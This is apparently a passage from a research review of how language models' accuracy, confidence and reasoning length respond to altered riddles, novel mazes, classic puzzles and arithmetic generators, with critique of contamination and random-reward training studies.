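In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models and do not report choosing riddles because models had failed them. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be correct. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Sunday" can simply mean the day.

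Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people, who answered six items each, scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest drop, from 98.8% to 30.1%. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more of a riddle a model could reproduce, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. But models that recall the originals equally well can differ widely on the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43%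 of the riddles almost exactly, yet one failed most of the altered versions and the other solved nearly all of them.

Some of the models' mistakes are understandable, because "How is this possible?" is an odd question about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, and a helpful reader may look for a trick. But Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that worked logically, and most people had no trouble, so the wording can't explain the whole drop. A more serious limitation is that they report not using any model's extended-reasoning mode. In Malek and colleagues' results, models that reason at length before answering generally did better on simplified puzzles, so the 2026 figures may be much worse than the same models would achieve in that mode. Fascendini and colleagues also left the Gemini models on their default settings. If the default for Gemini 3.1 Pro included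 some hidden reasoning, that could explain its lead.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models, including the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on puzzles in their original form. All nine solved an old riddle whose answer is the letter E, but only GPT-6.1 Sol solved a less familiar one whose answer is "infinite". Because the puzzles were unaltered, these results can't show whether the models would notice that a puzzle's trick had been removed.

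### Using simplified puzzles to test confidence

Both experiments score models' answers but don't ask how confident the models are. They would be easy to extend, because the same small edit makes a riddle easier for people and harder for many models. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence on the altered riddles should drop steeply if it follows the model's own success rate, rise if it follows difficulty for people, and stay about the same if it is based on the original riddle the model recognises.

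Unchanged confidence on an altered puzzle would still be ambiguous. A model that mistakes the altered riddle for the original may recall the old answer quickly and with high probability, so a confidence signal from its own processing would also be high, though it would reflect the original question. Altered puzzles that the model solves nearly every time are therefore more informative. If the model still states low confidence on them, declines them, or reasons for as long as the original puzzle required, poor performance can't be the reason, and the most likely one is their resemblance to a hard puzzle. In 2026, plenty of such items could have been found for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rather few for Claude Opus 4.6.

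### Matching the old and new versions

Two variants of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, show why difficulty is hard to match. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changed the numbers in the problems and added irrelevant information. Malek and colleagues note that both changes lowered common models' scores. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant sentence gives any reader more to sort out, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model had relied on recall. For GSM1k, also from 2024, people wrote new problems, and the researchers checked that the two sets had similar human solve rates and numbers of steps per solution. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well as before. This comparison is fairer, but it matches difficulty for people, and difficulty for models still has to be measured.

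Researchers don't always decide whether a variant should be as hard as the original problem or easier. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with new answers. They describe the variants as keeping the original reasoning structure, and elsewhere as making the question as trivial as possible. This hardly affects their study, since a model that gives the old answer to a new question is wrong either way. But it would be a serious problem in a study of confidence or effort, because a model ought to respond differently to an equally hard variant and a trivial one. When a model found an unintended but logically valid answer, they rewrote the puzzle to rule it out, a precaution worth copying.

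To match two versions of a task on difficulty for the model, an experimenter has to run the model many times on both. With 20 attempts at a task that the model solves half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The difference between two such versions has a standard error of 16 points, so a gap of 30 points on a single pair could be due to chance. The average difference over 100 pairs has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so matching two sets of tasks is much easier than matching each task with its partner.

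Choosing only the pairs whose measured rates agree creates the same selection problem as MIRAGE. Some pairs will agree by luck and differ on the next run. The experimenter can avoid this by using one batch of attempts to choose pairs and another to check that they match.

### Near-copies in training data

Even a well-matched rewording can be familiar to the model. A task with new terms, new numbers and instructions in German is usually still a near-copy of the original, as Spiesberger and colleagues use the term. If the model trained on a dozen other versions of the task, rewording it once more removes very little of that familiarity.

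Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its initial training text. They used embeddings to find likely matches, which language models then judged. They found at least one near-copy for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems.

The MBPP figure is solid, since the judge accepted about 40% of the closest matches. The Codeforces figure is less certain. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1.4% of them would find a "near-copy" for 76% of problems even if none existed. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs. A second, stronger model then reviewed the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the errors. The figure could also be too low, because the first judge missed 30% of one type of Codeforces near-copy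 and the search did not cover most of the initial training text.

Developers' usual filters would have caught few of these near-copies, because the filters look for shared strings of text. The best single method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces matches, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. Passing such a filter is therefore almost no evidence that a reworded task is new to the model.

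Training on near-copies of some benchmark items can also raise accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by the same amount on the other half. Training on texts that only shared a topic with the items had almost no effect. In a more realistic test, they mixed in four near-copies of each chosen item per 10,000 training examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining items than models trained on clean data, although part of Olmo's lead came from a decline in the clean version. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, however, near-copies barely helped, and one heavily altered kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

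These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how near-copies affect a model's confidence or effort. One incidental finding, that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a near-copy in the training data, suggests a link. A model that was simply more confident about familiar kinds of problem would then be more confident about easier ones, and would seem to be judging difficulty. Rewording the problems would not remove that correlation, because the easy ones would still be more familiar. An experimenter needs tasks whose familiarity doesn't vary with difficulty, and the most direct way to get them is to generate a kind of task that the model has not encountered at any level of difficulty.

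## Reasoning length on mazes from unfamiliar generators

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they tend to write more when a problem is harder. Many researchers take this as a sign of adaptive effort, meaning that the model estimates how much work a problem needs and adjusts the length of its reasoning to match. If they are right, an evaluator can use that length to infer how difficult the model estimates a problem to be.

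But a model's reasoning can get longer on harder problems without the model estimating their difficulty. A long multiplication has more steps than a short one, so a model that writes one line per step will write more. The model may also have learned from its training data that olympiad problems have longer solutions than school arithmetic, which is the training-data confound. Or it may fail to find a solution and keep writing until it reaches a limit. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to know what solutions were in the training data, and for commercial models only the developers know that.

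### A model that has seen only mazes

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch. They used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with random initial weights and a vocabulary reduced to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, report further results from the same set-up, including the correlations.

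Each problem is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with walls, a start and a goal. The model writes a record of a search and then a path. In training, the records came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and next explores the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) estimates the remaining steps as the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell three steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal scores 8, so A* explores it before a cell that scores 10. The search ends when A* explores the goal. With this estimate, it always finds a shortest path.

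The record gets one line when A* adds a cell to its list and another when it explores a cell. Palod and colleagues use the number of these operations as their measure of difficulty. In one of their examples, the goal is four steps away across open ground and the record has 25 lines. A maze full of dead ends produces far more. The count is exact, but it measures the work A* does, not how hard the maze is for a person or a model.

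The training set contained 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. Two of the other generators, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search, also make mazes without loops, though depth-first search favours long corridors. The "drunkard's walk" carves out open caves, and a fifth generator turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second model on 500,000 of these random-wall mazes. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind that each model solved.

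| Test mazes | Model trained on Wilson mazes | Model trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson (new mazes) | 79.9 | 40.8 |
| Kruskal | 83.2 | 44.6 |
| Depth-first search | 54.0 | 19.9 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 56.2 |

On new Wilson mazes, the length of the first model's records had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A*'s records. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few extremely long records distort it while barely affecting the ranks. On random-wall mazes, a type this model had never seen, both correlations were 0.02 (p = .518 for the ordinary one). With 1,000 mazes, a true ordinary correlation much above 0.08 is unlikely.

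Palod and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, and it solved five. On some of the easiest, it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens, far more than a record of a real A* search would take. A* adds and explores each of the 900 cells roughly once at most, which comes to about 1,800 lines, or 9,000 tokens at five tokens a line.

They conclude that reasoning length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs. On this view, the close match on Wilson mazes comes from approximate recall.

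### Length in attempts that fail

The correlation of 0.02 is weaker evidence against adaptive effort than it seems, because the model solved none of the random-wall mazes. The correlation therefore comes entirely from failed attempts, some of which may have stopped only at the token limit. A person who hasn't understood a puzzle's rules may also work on it for a time unrelated to the number of steps it requires.

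The empty grids are trivial for A*, but they are very hard for a model that fails 95 out of 100. Like a simplified puzzle that a model gets wrong, they are easy only by an outside standard. The long reasoning records fit the grids' difficulty for the model quite well, although "effort" overstates what they show, since not all of the text can have been useful search.

Kruskal's mazes would make a better test, since the first model had never seen them and still solved 83.2%. Wilson mazes would make a harder test for the second model, which solved 40.8% of them after training only on random walls. The correlation within either set would show whether reasoning length increases with the work required on unfamiliar mazes that the model can handle. The correlations over all five generators together (0.008 for the first model and 0.197 for the second, with rank correlations of 0.413 and 0.509) don't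 show this, because they mix differences between generators with differences within each one, as a pooled AUC does.

"Recall" is also too weak a description of what the first model did on Wilson mazes. The test mazes were new, and Valmeekam and colleagues checked the records with a program that simulates the search line by line. Of the records with a correct path, 97.7% were valid A* searches. The model produced those records by carrying out a procedure on each maze, so their length counts as a signal from the attempt, even if the procedure works only on familiar kinds of maze.

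The procedure's accuracy also fell quickly on familiar kinds of mazes when they needed longer searches than those in training. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. Raising a difficulty setting past the trained range can thus make problems less familiar as well as harder, and an experimenter then can't tell which change caused the failures.

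Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the search records among the training mazes, so that each maze was paired with another maze's record and the record's length was unrelated to the maze's difficulty. A model trained this way on Wilson mazes solved 83.3% of new ones, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the correct records and 10.0% for one trained without records. Writing a record evidently helped, but training on matching records helped no more than training on shuffled ones. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that the length of a model's reasoning tracks what each problem needs just because reasoning improves its answers.

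### Token counts and human response times

The main evidence on the other side comes from large models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six sets of problems with known human response times: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational reasoning and intuitive judgements about causes. Within each set, the number of reasoning tokens correlated with the response times at 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the set, model and reasoning setting. Across the six sets' averages, the correlation was about 0.89.

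The correlation across sets is higher than most of the others, but it is weaker evidence. It is based on six points, and a rule as crude as "vignettes need more words than sums" could produce it. That rule can't explain the correlations within sets. But response times measure difficulty for people, and if a model had learned solution lengths from human writing, the length of its reasoning would correlate with them too. The earlier work on probes found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on competition problems that are hard for people even when it solved them reliably, so length can follow human difficulty even when the problems are easy for the model.

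Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Extra numbers and digits also lengthen the question, so the extra tokens in those comparisons could be a response to length rather than difficulty. Carrying reliably slowed people on sums written in digits but not on sums written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B also used reliably more tokens for carrying on sums written in digits. Question length wouldn't explain this, because a sum can require carrying without being longer. But a carry adds a step to the written working, so the model may have used more tokens without judging the sum to be harder.

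Their main result is that the match with people stayed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They take this to mean that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens, and describe the outcome as a compiled representation of difficulty, which is close to the proposed confound. However, they acknowledge that the test is uninformative if the effort setting doesn't change reasoning length, and on arithmetic it hardly did. Their statistical tests of the invariance were also inconclusive.

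### Difficulty set in advance

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) varied difficulty through the design of the task instead of inferring it from response times. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. A pair is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other does not. It is hard when both contain the same slur or neither contains one, because the judge then has to consider the topic, the author or the replies.

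People took 31% longer on pairs with matching language than on the rest, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. For single decisions, the correlation between a model's tokens and a person's time was only 0.15 to 0.19. But individual response times are very noisy, and Davidson estimates that even a predictor using the main effects of every factor he varied would reach only about 0.26. When he averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups did not raise them, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase.

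The design removes several cues, since the posts share a format and have similar lengths, and the comparisons have no correct answer that a model could have memorised. Davidson notes that the models may still have learned a general tendency to write more about ambiguous comparisons. The hard pairs are also immediately recognisable because both posts use the same word.

An analysis of 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning supports an explanation based on the attempt. The summaries mentioned the posts' topic in 95% of cases when the slurs matched and 78% when they differed. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs matched. The extra length seems to come partly from additional considerations, which a judge needs only when the most obvious one doesn't settle the matter. Such summaries may not describe the model's actual computation, so this evidence is suggestive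 at best.

A stronger control would be to invent words and rank their severity at random in each policy. The same two words would then be close in severity under one policy and far apart under another. If the model reasoned longer whenever the current policy made the choice between them close, what it had learned about the words in training couldn't explain the difference.

### Words the models had not seen

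Nonsense words are closer to unfamiliar material, and the match with people mostly disappeared when they were used. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented strings that follow Italian spelling patterns. In one experiment, people and models chose which of two strings was closer in meaning to a real word, for instance whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" better suits *alcolismo* (alcoholism). In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real words. The researchers counted tokens for the two reasoning models among the five tested, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

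Only one of the eight correlations between token counts and human response times was statistically reliable, at 0.28 for o4-mini. With eight independent tests, at least one such result would appear by chance about a third of the time. A second measure, how evenly people split between the two options, correlated with o4-mini's token counts at 0.34 and 0.29 in the second experiment, but never reliably with DeepSeek-R1's.

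One would expect this result if the match on arithmetic and logic depended on familiar material, or if nonsense words were hard for people and models for different reasons. People pick up hints of meaning from groups of letters, but a model receives the string in fragments that may split those groups. In the first experiment, the two reasoning models did not agree with people's choices reliably more often than chance, so the models' difficulties may have had little in common with people's to begin with.

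The experiments were also small, with 50 items each. At that size, a true correlation of 0.24, the lowest that Hu and Wang found, would fail to reach significance about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times on every item, which allows a further check. If reasoning length follows the model's own uncertainty, a model should write more on items where its three answers disagree, regardless of how hard people find them.

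### What a small imitator can show about large models

The maze model was trained to imitate A*'s record token by token, including its length. Developers train large reasoning models partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and usually doesn't constrain the reasoning. If hard problems need more steps, attempts that take those steps will succeed more often, and training will reinforce longer reasoning on those problems. A model could then learn to match the length of its reasoning to what a problem requires, without any demonstration to copy.

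Davidson similarly argues against the idea that models merely imitate longer solutions for harder problems. Hu and Wang cite related evidence from an earlier study of models trained to imitate the reasoning of other models. The original models, trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 0.64 on a measure of how well they matched human response times, while their imitators averaged only 0.34. This suggests that imitation doesn't fully explain the match, although imitators are usually also smaller and weaker than the models they copy.

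Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their maze models with reinforcement learning. After this training on random-wall mazes, the second model's accuracy on them rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model improved on loop-free mazes but still solved none of the random-wall ones. These results cover validity and accuracy, so they don't show how reinforcement learning affects reasoning length.

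The choice of difficulty measure also matters. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, gave large models ten kinds of task that let them vary the number of steps and the number of possible states separately. Checking whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, for example, takes one step per bit but involves only two states. For each model they found the length at which its answers were most often correct, which isn't necessarily the length the model writes. This best length had a correlation of about 0.8 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. An evaluator who had varied only the number of states might have concluded that length has little to do with difficulty.

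The maze experiments show that reasoning length can correlate almost perfectly with difficulty on familiar problems and not at all on unfamiliar ones. They don't show that this happens in large models, and the nonsense words are only weak evidence that it does. Davidson suggests comparing models built from the same base with and without reinforcement learning. Running that comparison on tasks at several distances from the training data would test the effects of both reinforcement learning and familiarity.

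### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

Researchers can't choose what a commercial model has seen in training, so they often generate new puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-disputed paper from Apple, did this partly because of contamination. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of a mathematics examination than on the 2024 edition, but models had scored lower, which suggested that the older problems had been in the models' training data. The paper instead used four puzzles with adjustable sizes, and a program checked every move.

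In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out that this puzzle has no single formula for solution length, because the length depends on both the number of pairs and the size of the boat.

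The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which they stopped solving them. Beyond that size they wrote less, although most runs were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish. That would be self-knowledge, but a simpler explanation is possible for the Tower of Hanoi. Textbooks give the formula for the number of moves, so a model can know before it starts that ten disks take 1,023 moves, and cut its answer short for that reason. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, quotes a replication in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

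Shojaee and colleagues present the puzzles as a way to avoid contamination, but acknowledge in an appendix that the models' training data probably includes standard solutions to all of them. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks may be a new instance, but the models have probably been trained on other instances of the same puzzle.

Their own results show how much the puzzle family matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks, its first wrong move came at around move 100, while in River Crossing it got no further than about move 4. The number of possible positions can't explain this, because River Crossing has fewer. Six people and a boat on two banks have at most 128 arrangements, while five disks on three pegs have 243.

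Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. That may be right, but scarcity doesn't obviously explain failure at three pairs, because three couples and a two-person boat is the textbook size of an old puzzle with nearly the same rules. Lawsen suggests instead that models succeed on the Tower of Hanoi because each move follows from a simple rule. A player who knows the rule never has to search, whereas River Crossing requires checking who is left with whom after every trip. To test the scarcity explanation, researchers could count worked examples of both puzzles in an open training set such as Olmo 3's and see whether models trained on it fail at the sizes with few or no examples.

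### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen also found that some of the original River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for three can't carry six or more pairs across under these rules, yet the evaluation marked every failure on them as an error. This affects measurements of reasoning length as well as accuracy, because a model that correctly stops when it notices a puzzle is impossible would appear to be giving up on a plot of tokens against puzzle size.

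Lawsen's other objection was that long answers exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. But the limit can't explain most of the failures, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early. Early stopping doesn't explain the errors very well either, since with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

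When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models mostly succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed on much smaller towers when it had to list the moves, and the newer Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. He ran too few trials for a firm estimate, and the models may have recalled the program, since writing it is a standard exercise for beginners. Still, the same puzzle can take 330,000 tokens or a few thousand depending on the form of the answer, so raw length is a poor measure of effort. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed don't show where models of late 2026 would fail.

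### Fresh instances and held-out families

The maze experiments show that novelty comes in degrees. A new Wilson maze is a new instance of a kind the model was trained on. A Kruskal maze comes from a program absent from its training, but the model solved slightly more of those than of Wilson mazes, so the change of program mattered little. Only the caves, random walls and empty grids were a new kind of maze for the model, and even they shared the grid, symbols and rules of the training mazes. Experimenters who use a held-out generator should therefore report what it changes, and check how often the model solves its mazes before interpreting the length of the model's reasoning.

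For a large model, a suitable puzzle would need newly invented rules and a check that every instance has a solution. The shortest solution could always have 20 moves, while the amount of search needed to find it varied. Prompts and answers would then have the same length at every level of difficulty, and the model would have no textbook formula for predicting an instance's difficulty. If, among the instances it solved reliably, the model still wrote more on those that needed more search, the extra length would most likely come from the attempt to solve them.

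## Random rewards and a newly written arithmetic generator

In 2025, some language models became much better at a public mathematics test after training that rewarded their answers at random. One group of researchers concluded that training can bring out habits a model already has. Another group suspected that the models remembered the test, and checked this by writing a program that generates new arithmetic problems. The dispute is about accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on confidence and effort, but it is a rare case in which researchers used random feedback and a held-out generator together.

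### Rewards decided by chance

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, and a program normally gives an answer a reward of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO, a common version of the method, sets the direction and size of the change for answer i by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

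Here r stands for the rewards of all the answers to the same problem. If a coin toss sets the rewards, right and wrong answers are equally likely to get above-average rewards, so the changes should cancel out over many problems.

Shao, Li and colleagues tried this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much it gained from each kind of reward.

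| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also helped the Qwen model less on newer problems. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American math competition, it gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 problems, which postdate its training data, it gained at most 4.5 points from any reward except the correct one. This suggests that the model remembered some of the 2024 problems, but each year has only 30 problems, so the difference between 10.2 and 4.5 points is less than two problems.

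### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits from earlier training. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

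If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for just under half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, which raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that is good at it. Code can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model still gained as much on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues rewarded particular wrong answers only if these contained no code.

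Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of training can change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20% of the old value, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, above any possible probability, so its rise is unrestricted. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, though some runs still improved by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

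The starting score of 49.4% was also unusually low for this model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 50.6% with the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question, and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, so the training may mostly have recovered accuracy lost to the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original paper, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object similarly to several studies of this kind, arguing that training should at least beat better prompting.

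### Finishing problems from their opening words

A poor prompt can explain why the score had room to rise, but not how the model could reach 72.2%. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen the problems. They gave models the first part of each problem and asked them to continue it, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. A model that hasn't seen a problem is unlikely to reproduce the rest of it word for word, even if it has learned mathematics. The table shows how often models did so when given the first 60% of a problem.

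| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen base models were trained on many of the older problems. But a low completion rate doesn't show that a model is free of contamination. Qwen3-14B, the assistant built from Qwen3-14B-Base, shares its early training yet completed far fewer problems. Its later training may have made it less likely to continue a text or less able to recall the exact words. An old benchmark also hasn't necessarily leaked, since the Qwen models completed fewer than 1% of the problems in Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

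Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama3.1-8B only 2.4%. Llama3.1-8B is a poor comparison because it solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same set-up. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the partial ones. A model can therefore answer some partial problems correctly with much less recall, perhaps because the opening gives enough information or the answer is a small, easily guessed number. But Qwen's rate is far too high to be explained by guessing.

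### Arithmetic from a new generator

Wu and colleagues then wrote RandomCalculation, a generator that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. Its difficulty setting is the number of operations, from 1 to 20. To make an expression with i operations, the program joins two finished expressions, one with j operations and the other with i − 1 − j, using a random plus, minus, times or division sign. It produces 1,000 problems at each setting.

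Exact answers often have many decimal places, and a model that earned a reward only for matching all of them would almost never earn one. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 1,000 and the model answers 990, the reward is 0.495. A wrong answer can earn almost half the credit if it is close enough, so a higher average reward doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

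They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and tested it each time on 300 other problems of the same length. With correct rewards, its average reward rose steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most a small gain on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared at ten steps. With inverted rewards, which gave credit for wrong answers, performance quickly collapsed.

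Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because a strong model should also have gained from random rewards on new problems. But besides being new, the RandomCalculation problems require long decimal arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, and the training set was different too. If the chat template barely lowers the model's accuracy on bare expressions, random rewards would have had little lost accuracy to restore there, whether or not the problems had leaked. Wu and colleagues also report that the model's MATH-500 answers changed much less during training than its RandomCalculation answers did. They interpret this as a sign of recall, but answers to long calculations with many decimals probably vary more between attempts anyway.

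A better comparison would use only MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 273 of the 500 when given the first 60% of each. If random rewards mainly help the model retrieve memorised answers, most of the improvement should be on those 273. If they mainly strengthen a useful habit, the other 227 should improve as well. Each group would need its own starting score without the template, because a model may already solve most of the problems it remembers.

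### What the difficulty setting measures

Without leaked answers, accuracy should fall as calculations get longer. It did with the chat template, but without the template it peaked at three steps and then declined. A three-step expression can hardly need less work on average than a one-step one, so difficulty for the model didn't quite match the number of steps. Perhaps very short expressions look less like the exercises the model has seen.

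The number of steps is also only a rough measure of the work in a single problem. One of the five-step examples is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The correct answer is about 8586.0004. The middle part contributes less than 0.0004, so a model that ignored it and added the two squares would get 8586 and earn more than 99.9% of the reward.

Although RandomCalculation problems are new, a model has probably learned from other arithmetic in its training data that long calculations are more prone to errors. More steps also make the prompt longer, as a larger grid does in the invented game from the first section. A generator could instead hold the length constant and vary the numbers, since 50 × 20 is easier than 47 × 23 but just as long. That removes length as a cue, though a model may still have learned that round numbers are easy.

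### Later work on random rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, although clipping does make the model's answers less varied. They also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen and may share some of its training data, so the Llama gains are better evidence against contamination. They argue that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that could be randomly rewarded, so training on random rewards harms it less and is more likely to improve it.

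Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, using versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. The version from the end of the main training stage solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next version had begun a further stage of training on selected text, some of it aimed at particular tasks. It started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, with four of its eight runs reaching 59% to 77.5%.

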